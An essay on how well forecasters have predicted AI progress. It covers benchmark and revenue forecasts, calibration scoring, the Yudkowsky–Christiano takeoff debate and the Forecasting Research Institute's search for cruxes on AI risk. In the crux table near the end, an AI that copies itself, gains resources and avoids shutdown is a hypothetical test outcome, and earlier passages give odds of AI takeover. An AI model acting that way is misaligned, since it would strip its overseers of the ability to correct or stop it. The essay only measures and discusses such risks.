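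Superforecasters no longer expect AI to develop more slowly than AI experts do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected "advanced AI" in 2060 and the experts expected it in 2046, with the milestone defined to include passing a two-hour Turing test. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP about AGI in spring 2026, the superforecasters' median year was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The two milestones were defined differently, so the 2022 and 2026 dates aren't directly comparable. Over nine months, superforecasters had also raised their estimate of how important AI will be by 2040, by about twice as much as the experts had.

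### Effects on the economy

Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd agreed, writing in early 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The median LEAP expert expects white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, which is less than the 6.8% that past growth would suggest but far from mass unemployment.

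This success is weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive, because someone who expected it in 2030 and someone who expected it in 2090 could both have predicted a normal economy in 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the 2025 results largely support him, apart from revenue. Revenue is a large exception because it suggests that customers found the models useful. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach \$90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies reached \$100 billion by July.

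Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and sales, which is a reason to expect faster progress on both. That record is a much weaker reason to expect earlier effects on employment, where cautious forecasts have not been wrong so far.

### Why the forecasts were too low

People who take part in forecasting tournaments learn to expect little change, and they usually score better for it. The no-change rule did well in 2022 even against superforecasters. Someone who has learned from hundreds of political questions that dramatic events rarely happen will also expect little change when forecasting AI.

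Forecasters would have done better by extending the faster trend, but Todd explains that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the new pace would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the slow and fast trends, which was sensible because unusually fast progress often slows down. The fast trend continued, so his forecasts were too low. The same caution would have helped him forecast hydrogen costs, which didn't fall as expected.

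Todd's other mistake was not fully appreciating that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Scores on many tests follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. On such a curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of solving a problem, $p/(1-p)$, by a constant factor. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:49 to 1:24, and going from 10% to 20% slightly more than doubles them, from 1:9 to 1:4. Going from 10% to 12%, also a two-point rise, increases them by less than a quarter.

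Suppose a model scores 2% and its successor scores 4%. Someone who expects each new model to add two more points will predict 20% for the ninth successor, but if the odds of a correct answer double each time, the successors will score about 4, 8, 14, 25, 40, 57, 72, 84 and 91%. Scores on FrontierMath followed roughly this pattern. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so the odds doubled five times in the first period and about four and a half times in the second. In percentage points, progress seems to speed up suddenly and then slow down, but the odds doubled at a fairly steady rate, though somewhat faster in 2026.

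Forecasting with an S-curve does not always work, however. Some people in the AI Digest survey used the same reasoning about SWE-Bench Verified and expected scores to rise steeply toward 90%, but their forecasts were too high. Scores can stall because a test contains faulty questions or a few very hard ones, and the S-curve does not show when this will happen.

AI forecasters have made similar mistakes. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Yet in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and in September OpenAI announced the computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof. AI systems learn from the same records of the past as people, and may pick up the same expectation that little will change. Fear of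 looking foolish probably isn't the main cause of these mistakes, because AI systems have no careers or reputations to protect.

### Could it be bad luck?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", but he adds that some experts doubt there is any problem to explain. There is a good case for their view, because questions about AI's test scores are not independent. For an unbiased forecaster, each outcome has an even chance of landing above the median forecast. If ten questions were independent, all ten outcomes would land above their medians only once in 1,024 tries, so that result would be strong evidence of bias. But if the ten questions were perfectly correlated, an unbiased forecaster would be too low on all ten half the time.

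In 2022, the superforecasters made one large mistake, about how fast language models would improve, and it affected their answers to several questions. Well-calibrated people sometimes make mistakes like that, which excuses much of the 2022 result. It doesn't excuse all of it, because even if the four AI results are treated as a single event, the superforecasters gave that event no more than a 2.3% chance.

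Correlation explains less when the errors continue in the same direction from year to year. Forecasters who were too low in 2022 could raise their estimates for 2023, and if they raised them by the right amount, they should have been as likely to be too high as too low. Alexander writes that the top forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Unbiased forecasters would guess too low five years in a row about 3% of the time, and Steinhardt's superforecasters failed to catch up even after a year of feedback. This suggests that forecasters learn from their surprises but adjust too little.

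Selective reporting also weakens the case for bias, because people write about the forecasts that failed and rarely list the AI questions that superforecasters got roughly right. The AI Digest survey is less prone to this problem because its organisers chose the questions in advance. Its medians were close on most of the tests, although the forecasters were AI enthusiasts. The evidence for a persistent bias is therefore fairly good for superforecasters but weak for AI forecasters in general.

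Todd says he had corrected both of his mistakes by the end of 2025, and that his forecasts became more accurate. His forecast that the leading AI companies' combined revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 may even turn out too high. If superforecasters have corrected their own mistakes, some of their forecasts for 2027 should also be too high. If nearly all of them are too low again, it would be hard to attribute that to luck.

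## What happens when people write down their intuitions and score them?

Todd could find the mistakes in his forecasts because he had written them down with dates and numbers. Most opinions about AI are too vague to check this way. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) pointed out that sceptics would say AI can never reason, but not that it will never beat a person at Go, because someone could refute that. Enthusiasts would say AI will be as smart as people with PhDs, but not that it will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. Carlini invited readers to commit to specific predictions by taking a quiz.

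### Carlini's quiz

The quiz had about 30 questions on what would be true in 2027 and 2030. Half were yes-or-no questions, such as whether people would be able to buy a robot that does their laundry, and readers gave a probability for each. The rest were about quantities, such as the value of the leading AI companies, US unemployment, the cost of training a model, and how many theorems AI would be the first to prove. For these, readers gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. Each reader got a permanent link to their answers and could ask for an email reminder every January from 2026 to 2030.

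The question about theorems shows how a vague intuition can become a forecast. One reader felt that language models are good at predicting what people already know and bad at new reasoning. If so, AI should prove few new theorems, and someone with this intuition could write down a range such as 0 to 2 by 2027. Many readers thought zero was likely. But by summer 2026, according to the blog post *hurtling through 2026*, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, and the Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. Anyone whose range stopped at 2 was wrong and now has a reason to doubt the intuition behind it.

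Carlini (2025) published the readers' answers in February 2025, when it was too early to grade them. One question was what percentage of the participants in a major programming contest the best available AI would beat. Each reader gave a range and claimed to be 90% sure that it contained the right answer. Readers were free to answer "0 to 100", but their ranges were so narrow and so different from one another that no single number fell inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers were therefore certain to be wrong, whatever the result.

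Carlini saw similar overconfidence throughout the quiz, which makes bad luck on one question a less likely explanation. If no number lies inside more than half of the readers' ranges on any question, then at most half of all their ranges can contain the correct answer, whatever the answers turn out to be.

Individual readers can also learn something from about 15 ranges. If a person is calibrated, at least 11 of their ranges will contain the answer about 99% of the time. Someone whose ranges each have a 50% chance of containing the answer will reach 11 about 6% of the time. The answers are correlated, which makes the test weaker than it would be with independent answers, but it should still expose severe overconfidence.

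Counting hits alone would give a perfect score to someone who always answered "0 to 100". A standard remedy, the interval score, adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing. For a 90% range from $l$ to $u$, where $d$ is the distance by which the answer falls outside it, the score is

$$S = (u - l) + 20d$$

and lower is better. Suppose the best AI beats 100% of the contestants. A range of 90 to 100 scores 10, and a range of 0 to 100 scores 100. A range of 60 to 80 scores 420, because it has a width of 20 and misses by another 20. Under this rule, a confident miss can cost far more than a range too wide to be useful.

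Some readers were more overconfident than others. On questions about training costs and deaths caused by AI, those who expected little from AI were the most certain. Readers who thought training a model might cost tens of billions of dollars tended to give much wider ranges than those who were sure it would stay below a billion. Nearly everyone who thought AI might cause a million deaths also thought it might cause none.

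Some of the errors were about what AI could already do or what it already cost. A few readers put their upper limit for the programming contest below 50%, but Carlini thought OpenAI's o1 model had probably passed that level before they answered. By February 2025 its successor, o3, was in the top 1% of people on the programming site Codeforces. He also thought readers had forecast far too high a price for using AI, since the Chinese company DeepSeek already charged about \$1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) for a model nearly as good as the best. These readers may have had reasonable views about technology in general but out-of-date knowledge of AI.

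Carlini advises keeping very wide error bars. In a later essay that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Carlini wrote that he would not be surprised if language models outperformed experts at most economically useful cognitive tasks within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. This is reasonable, but without probabilities almost nothing could prove it wrong.

### Cotra's lists for 2026

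Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress in Planned Obsolescence, had the impression that in earlier years she had underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated its practical usefulness. She could not check, because she had not recorded clear predictions. In December 2024 she recorded predictions in the AI Digest survey, and a year later she found she had made the opposite mistakes. She had overestimated AI's scores on nearly every test except FrontierMath, and underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting about \$17 billion when the true figure was about \$30 billion.

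Because she had a number, she could look for the cause of the error. She had multiplied the survey's out-of-date starting figure by nearly four. Applying the same multiple to the better figure of about \$6.4 billion gives about \$24 billion, so the bad starting figure explains about half of her error. The rest came from underestimating growth.

She listed five tasks that AI could not yet do but would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, and five that it probably still would not be able to do.

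| Subject | AI will probably manage | AI will probably not manage |
|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win as often as a top player at a complex new game |
| Planning | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Organise a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a somewhat coherent plot | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry |
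| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal |

She was about 80% confident in each prediction, so she expected to get about eight of the ten right. The pairs also show whether she overestimated or underestimated progress. If AI progresses more slowly than she thought, she will be wrong about tasks in the middle column, and if it progresses faster, about tasks on the right.

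AI solved the hardest Olympiad problem in July, when several systems got perfect scores, according to *hurtling through 2026*. It had not yet made an excellent text adventure that summer. People were still debating whether it could write a publishable mathematics paper, but the Navier–Stokes proof makes it hard to argue that AI's mathematics falls short of a top journal's standard. A strict grader could still question whether the agents worked from scratch, since OpenAI's mathematicians directed them.

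Even a final score of exactly eight would be weak evidence that Cotra is calibrated. If the predictions were independent, that result would be only about 2.5 times as likely for someone who is right 80% of the time as for someone who is right 60% of the time. She would need to repeat the exercise for several years.

She also gave numerical forecasts, each with a range she thought had a 60% chance of containing the answer. Her median forecast for the three companies' revenue was \$110 billion, with a range of \$60–300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined \$100 billion by July, so her median was probably too low again, but her range included higher figures. Her forecast for METR's time horizon at 50% success was 24 hours, up from just under five. This forecast may be impossible to grade, because in May METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

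Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to automate nearly all AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of it. By automation she meant that if the leading company fired its entire technical staff, its progress would slow by less than 25%. No company is likely to try this, so a grader would have to guess what would have happened. The low probabilities are still a useful record, because if the year ends without a catastrophe, nobody can fairly say that she had predicted one.

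### Garfinkel's case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Few prominent thinkers have published dated probabilities as Cotra has, so anyone deciding how far to trust the others has to look at their past statements. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to develop and popularise the idea that AI could cause human extinction. By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI with the wrong goals was almost certain to kill everyone.

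Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that people should give this estimate no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time. He put the risk of such a catastrophe this century in the low to middle single-digit percentages. He presented six examples and acknowledged that he had picked them because they looked bad.

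Two were predictions that had clearly failed. In the late 1990s, when he was about 20 or younger, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010. He thought it would be powerful enough to destroy the planet and that people would almost certainly misuse it. In 2001 he guessed that his small team would build an AI that surpassed humans sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

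Garfinkel considered the next three examples more debatable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and using little computing power to build an AI that would rewrite its own code and rapidly become far more powerful. By the early 2010s he put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, based on arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps. Later he used theorems about rational choice to predict how advanced AI would behave, but other researchers have disputed that the theorems support his conclusions. Finally, Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

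Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that half the examples were more than 15 years old and that Yudkowsky had long ago disowned his early views. He compared the nanotechnology prediction to a foolish high-school essay, and said he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism. He also didn't see the three debatable examples as mistakes, because he still agreed with Yudkowsky on them.

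Garfinkel answered that few teenagers who write foolish essays go on to found an organisation because of them. He also thought the old prediction was relevant because it closely resembled the current one. In both, Yudkowsky thought a new technology was very likely to kill everyone soon. His youth is a good reason to give the example less weight, but it shouldn't be ignored completely, because the two predictions are so similar. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, accepted that the 2001 prediction reflected badly on Yudkowsky's reasoning at the time.

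The 2008 debate was harder to judge. The writer Gwern Branwen thought deep learning had mostly confirmed Yudkowsky's view, because short, general programs had replaced many specialised ones. Paul Christiano thought Hanson had been closer on how gradual and widespread progress would be, but badly wrong about timelines. Garfinkel's criticism of the basement scenario has grown stronger since 2022, because the leading AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power and AI has become a very large business without any small team suddenly taking over. But Yudkowsky did not give the scenario a probability that anyone could now score.

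Critics also said Garfinkel had left out Yudkowsky's main success, which was to take the dangers of AI seriously when almost nobody else did. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argued that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who do original work. More cautious researchers may have few embarrassing predictions only because they made few bold claims.

Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually original, but did not think this made his probability estimates reliable. He imagined someone who in 2020 gave a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. After Russia invaded Ukraine, most people would have raised their estimates, but not close to 50%. The 50% estimate could still have been much too high, even though the early warning would have been useful.

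Ngo thought people could correct for overconfidence, for example by treating a 90% claim as 45%, and still take the ideas seriously. He doubted that halving a probability would change many decisions. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that halving matters a great deal when the probability is close to 100%. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only 1 case in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, preventing the pandemic matters in more than half of cases. So a funder who accepted Yudkowsky's general concern but not his near-certainty could make very different choices.

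Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference more fully or dropped it. He said he had picked the first examples that came to mind, and might remove the one about theorems. He still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. The two clear failures support this view, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how strong the bias is now.

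### Do qualitative predictions count as a track record?

Shortly before Garfinkel's post, the forecaster Jotto999 argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) that Yudkowsky had no forecasting record at all. He compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble and then takes credit for every fall in the market. He argued that to earn a reputation as a forecaster, people must publish scorable forecasts in advance, with probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck or selective quotation.

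Yudkowsky had implied that the forecasters on Metaculus kept reaching conclusions he had reached six years earlier, but he had not published forecasts that would allow a comparison. He said he avoided naming years partly because he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. Jotto999 replied that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that nobody can know how good their intuitions are without testing them. Jotto999 also credited Yudkowsky for making bets, including one with Christiano.

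Bensinger thought this meaning of "track record" was too narrow. The chemist Linus Pauling made great discoveries and later defended megadoses of vitamin C with bad arguments. Neither was a probability forecast, but both help people decide how far to trust his judgement. Bensinger also accused Jotto999 of a double standard for refusing to count Yudkowsky's qualitative successes and then sharing Garfinkel's list of qualitative failures. Jotto999 answered that it is fair to point out statements that look wrong when the person who made them claims to have anticipated events well but gives nobody a way to score him.

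Bensinger was right that the same standard should apply to successes and failures. But under his broader definition of a record, an outsider who counts the 2008 debate has to decide whether to believe Branwen or Christiano, who both knew the subject well and still disagreed about who had won. Jotto999's definition avoids this problem. Readers can use qualitative predictions to judge whose arguments are worth reading, but not to tell whether someone who says 90% should be saying 50%.

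### What a fair personal record requires

A fair record has to include all of a person's predictions. Suppose two people each make 100 bold claims, and one gets 20 wrong while the other gets 60 wrong. A critic looking for five failures will find them in both records, so finding them does not show who is more reliable. An admirer looking for five successes has the same problem. Yudkowsky's early AI forecasts also look better or worse depending on which one someone quotes. In 1999 he named 2020 as the most realistic date, but in 2001 his best guess was at least ten years earlier than that.

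How predictions are selected also affects how they score as a group. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades public statements, found that most predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, while Todd found that nearly everyone had underestimated it. These results need not conflict, because people who volunteer striking near-term predictions tend to expect fast progress, and surveys also include people who would never have made such predictions publicly.

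Predictions must also be on record before the outcome, because memory is unreliable. When Cotra checked which mistakes she usually made, she found the reverse of what she had thought. It also helps to fix the grading rules early. In mid-2026, *situational awareness a two year scorecard* graded the main predictions of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. It rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as undecided or too early to grade. It also stated what evidence would change each verdict, so readers can check whether later grades follow the same rules.

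Without a stated probability, nobody can tell a bad forecast from an unlucky one. Habryka thought Yudkowsky's 2001 range sounded like one he was about 70% sure of, and a calibrated person's 70% ranges miss three times in ten. Garfinkel treated the same words as a sign of overconfidence. A probability in the original text would have shown how sure Yudkowsky was.

Finally, fair grading requires comparing predictions with what other people expected at the time, as Shah recommended. This comparison changes how Cotra's forecasts for 2025 look. She said that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question, but her forecast of \$17 billion was slightly closer to the actual figure than the survey's median of \$16 billion. Her mistakes on test scores seemed smaller, but she did worse than the survey's median there, which the AI Futures Project reports was about right.

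The comparison may also support Yudkowsky's judgement about timelines, though not his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone. His 1999 prediction of 2020 was wrong, but the AI researchers whom Grace surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061. If HLMI arrives before about 2040, his date will have been closer than theirs, although he made his prediction 17 years earlier and about a slightly different event.

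Someone with a fair record on short-range questions may still be wrong about distant ones. Jotto999 accepted this, but argued that someone who is calibrated on AI questions three years ahead should have a better chance at thirty years than someone who isn't. The 2022 tournament can't settle this, because nearly all its participants were fairly skilled. It is reasonable to trust a badly calibrated person's 30-year forecasts less, since someone who is overconfident about next year is probably no more careful about 2055.

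## Can near-term predictions settle disagreements about the long term?

Two people can forecast next year carefully and still disagree completely about 2055. Finding out sooner which of them is right requires an earlier event that they also disagree about.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows how much such an event can reveal. If $A$ and $B$ are two long-term views and $E$ is a near-term event, then

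$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(E \mid A)}{P(E \mid B)}$$

The left side is the odds between the two views after the event. The first fraction on the right is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the event was under each view.

Suppose $A$ is the view that AI will transform the economy by 2045, $B$ is the view that it won't do so this century, and an observer gives each a 50% chance. If $A$ implies a 30% chance that AI will run a small company unaided by 2028 and $B$ implies 10%, seeing it happen would shift the odds 3 to 1 toward $A$, raising the observer's probability for $A$ to 75%. If it doesn't happen, the odds shift toward $B$ by only 90 to 70, or about 1.3 to 1. If both views imply an 80% chance, seeing it happen wouldn't change the odds, even if the achievement were impressive.

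### Quiet years count for little

Suppose one person thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 2%. On the first view, there is a 59% chance that five years will pass without a catastrophe. On the second, it is 90%. Five quiet years therefore favour the second view by

$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.90}\right)^5 \approx 1.5$$

to 1. It would take 27 quiet years for the evidence to reach 10 to 1, whereas a single catastrophe in the first year would favour the first view by 5 to 1.

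The higher the yearly risk someone predicts, the more strongly a few years without a disaster count against their view. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% a year gives only a 3% chance to five years without a disaster, so those years would favour the view that the risk is 2% a year by 29 to 1. But if someone thinks AI will be harmless until it passes a certain threshold, safe years before that point are almost no evidence against their view, even if they are nearly certain of disaster afterwards.

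Track records can be misleading when the events being forecast are rare. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or other large catastrophe, or one every 50 years on average. Until one happens, people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say roughly zero. There is an 82% chance that no catastrophe happens in the first ten years, and it takes about 34 years for the chance of at least one to reach 50%.

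Even then, the Brier score barely distinguishes the two forecasters. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the person who always said 2% would average 0.0196 and the person who always said zero would average 0.0200. The logarithmic score would clearly separate them, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens.

Sempere's argument is a good reason not to dismiss a warning just because nothing has happened yet. But it doesn't support the warning itself, since someone who estimates the risk at 2% when it is really one in a million would also go unrefuted for decades.

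### The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano

In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated in online chats, later published, whether AI would improve gradually. Both thought advanced AI could be extremely dangerous. Christiano expected AI to become very useful and visibly speed up economic growth before it could take over. Important technologies usually start out crude and improve as people invest in them, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to look fairly normal until AI crossed some threshold and quickly became far more powerful.

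A reader compared Yudkowsky's idea to a steam locomotive with a missing valve, which does not run at all until someone fits the valve, rather than running at 95% of full speed. Another reader replied that the history of steam engines supports Christiano's view, because the first engines were weak and inefficient, and it took many years to develop one powerful enough to pull a train.

Each man thought past events should already have surprised the other. Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Go programs had been improving by about one amateur rank a year, and in 2014 Nick Bostrom had written that, at this rate, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's win was the kind of sudden jump that people who trust smooth trends fail to foresee.

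Christiano replied that hardly anyone had invested in Go programs before DeepMind spent heavily on one, so a jump was not very surprising. But he conceded that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, was ahead of the trend, at first by an estimated five or six years and later by about ten. Yudkowsky objected that people can always find some measure that looks smooth afterwards. Christiano answered that his graph of Go programs dated from 2014.

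Christiano's evidence was the history of technology. Computers, aircraft, cars and solar panels all improved gradually, so he thought that someone who expected sudden leaps should be surprised most of the time. Nuclear weapons came closest to an exception, but even they took years of work and enormous spending. Yudkowsky did not think this history counted against him, because he expected AI to become unlike those technologies and ordinary trends to continue until then.

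Bayes' rule could not settle this, because neither man had written down before 2016 how likely AlphaGo was to win if his view was right. Each was deciding afterwards what the other should have predicted. Memory was an unreliable substitute for a written record. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee, but a reader found that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had put it at 65% the day before the match.

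### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including company profits, spending on AI and how often trends would break. Yudkowsky mostly declined to name a question to bet on. He thought the near future was too unpredictable for him to find many events he considered 75% likely and Christiano only 25%. He also cared more about what AI would be able to do than about the economic quantities Christiano wanted to forecast.

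A related discussion, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, shows how little their near-term expectations differed. Rohin Shah suggested that the two men agreed about basically everything until the moment when Yudkowsky expected AI to leap ahead, so no bet between them could pay out before then. Carl Shulman, a researcher who mostly sided with Christiano, proposed a possible warning sign that would support Yudkowsky's view: a sharp jump in AI's programming or mathematics scores caused by a single discovery rather than more investment. Yudkowsky agreed that such a jump was more likely on his view, but said he was not predicting one in the next three years, so three years without a jump would have been almost no evidence for either side.

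Shulman also predicted that the use of AI chips would keep growing at enormous rates. Yudkowsky found this plausible too, so the boom in AI chips since then favours neither side.

Christiano thought it much more likely than Yudkowsky did that the world economy would double within some four-year period before AI took over, and he was happy to bet on it. But Yudkowsky could be sure of winning only when AI takeover was very near, and the money would then be of little use to him. Sempere notes that the debates did not lead to a string of \$100,000 bets. He concludes that some people's views about AI are unfalsifiable until the catastrophe they expect, because they have no strong opinions about anything that would happen sooner.

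### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one near-term question they disagreed on. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out in 2022 what each had predicted about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest would be able to win a gold medal under the usual time limits in at least one contest from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years, but Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

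Christiano and Yudkowsky arrived at their probabilities without using their theories of AI. Christiano first gave a 4% chance that an AI would win a gold medal, then raised his estimate after looking through ten past Olympiads and finding that a few were easier for a machine than he had remembered. Yudkowsky heard that Metaculus put the chance of a similar event at about 8%, and doubled that to get his own estimate.

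In July 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad. According to *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), the model worked under the same rules as the students, with two exams of four and a half hours each and no internet access. The deadline caused some confusion because both men had at one point said "end of 2025". Christiano had clarified that the AI had to exist before the contest on the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The market resolved to yes, and he confirmed the result.

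Yudkowsky had given AI a 16% chance of winning a gold medal and Christiano had given it 8%, so the result favored Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, which Christiano called one "bit" of credit. If AI had failed, the ratio would have favored Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1. Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Yudkowsky gets 0.71 and Christiano 0.85, while someone who had said 50% would have got 0.25.

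Two people's forecasts can differ by 2 to 1 without the outcome favoring one person's theory by 2 to 1. One reader thought observers should raise Yudkowsky's relative weight by only about 5%, since neither he nor Christiano had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed that it would be unreasonable to tell others to double it. Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who had no stake in the debate, also thought a gold medal unlikely, so a low forecast was little evidence that someone believed in gradual progress.

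Christiano wrote beforehand that an AI winning a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also explained why it would be little evidence about the main dispute. Few people had been investing in AI that proves theorems, the work had little economic importance, and there was no trend to extrapolate. He expected smooth progress mainly in crowded, valuable fields.

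The intermediate results further weaken the case for a sudden takeoff. AI had reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, so its progress to gold looked fairly gradual. In 2025 it still failed to solve the hardest problem, as Christiano had predicted. The gold medal is decent evidence that AI was improving faster than he expected. But faster progress can still be smooth, so the medal does not show that Yudkowsky was right to expect a sudden leap.

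### Two months of searching for better questions

The Olympiad bet came from a few hours of thought. The Forecasting Research Institute spent much longer looking for good questions in April and May 2023, using adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025.

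They recruited 22 people. Eleven were worried about AI, mostly researchers recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The other eleven were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The two sides argued online and in video calls, and the sceptics could also question AI risk experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant 31.

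Participants in both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than \$1 trillion. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Little of even this small change came from the arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding does not explain the result well either. Scholars who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also seldom give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed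 such scholars and found that about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

The groups also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change the mind of at least one side. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made forecasts on the most promising. For each question, they estimated how likely a "yes" was and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if the answer were yes. The researchers then calculated the risk that each person's estimates implied if the answer were no. The table shows group medians for some of the questions, all of which concern events by about 2030.

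| Event | Chance: worried | Chance: sceptics | Risk if yes / no: worried | Risk if yes / no: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters put extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
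| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| US economy grows 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Some popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. Neither faster US growth nor a law requiring companies to test AI before release would have changed either group's median estimate. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which neither group thought likely, but both groups had indicated that this would hardly change how dangerous they think AI is.

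Each group would learn most if people it already trusted changed their minds. Sceptics would become much more worried if superforecasters did, but the median sceptic would not move at all if AI safety researchers became less worried. The answers to such questions show whom people defer to, but not what would persuade the superforecasters or the safety researchers.

### How much would the best crux help?

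The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown reduced the disagreement between the two sides the most. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two participants, called Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If testers find these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, widening the gap to 30.3 points. If they don't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to 19.2 points.

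Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find these abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. The researchers combined these into about 22%, which makes the expected gap

$$0.222 \times 30.3 + 0.778 \times 19.2 \approx 21.7$$

points, one point less than before. By the researchers' own measure, which uses logarithmic scores, the question would remove about 5% of the disagreement.

The expected narrowing comes from averaging the two people's forecasts. Under Yael's forecast of 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent person who expected new evidence to push her estimate in a particular direction would already have changed it. Under Blake's forecast of 15%, the expected gap is 20.9 points, so he expects Yael to move toward him on average.

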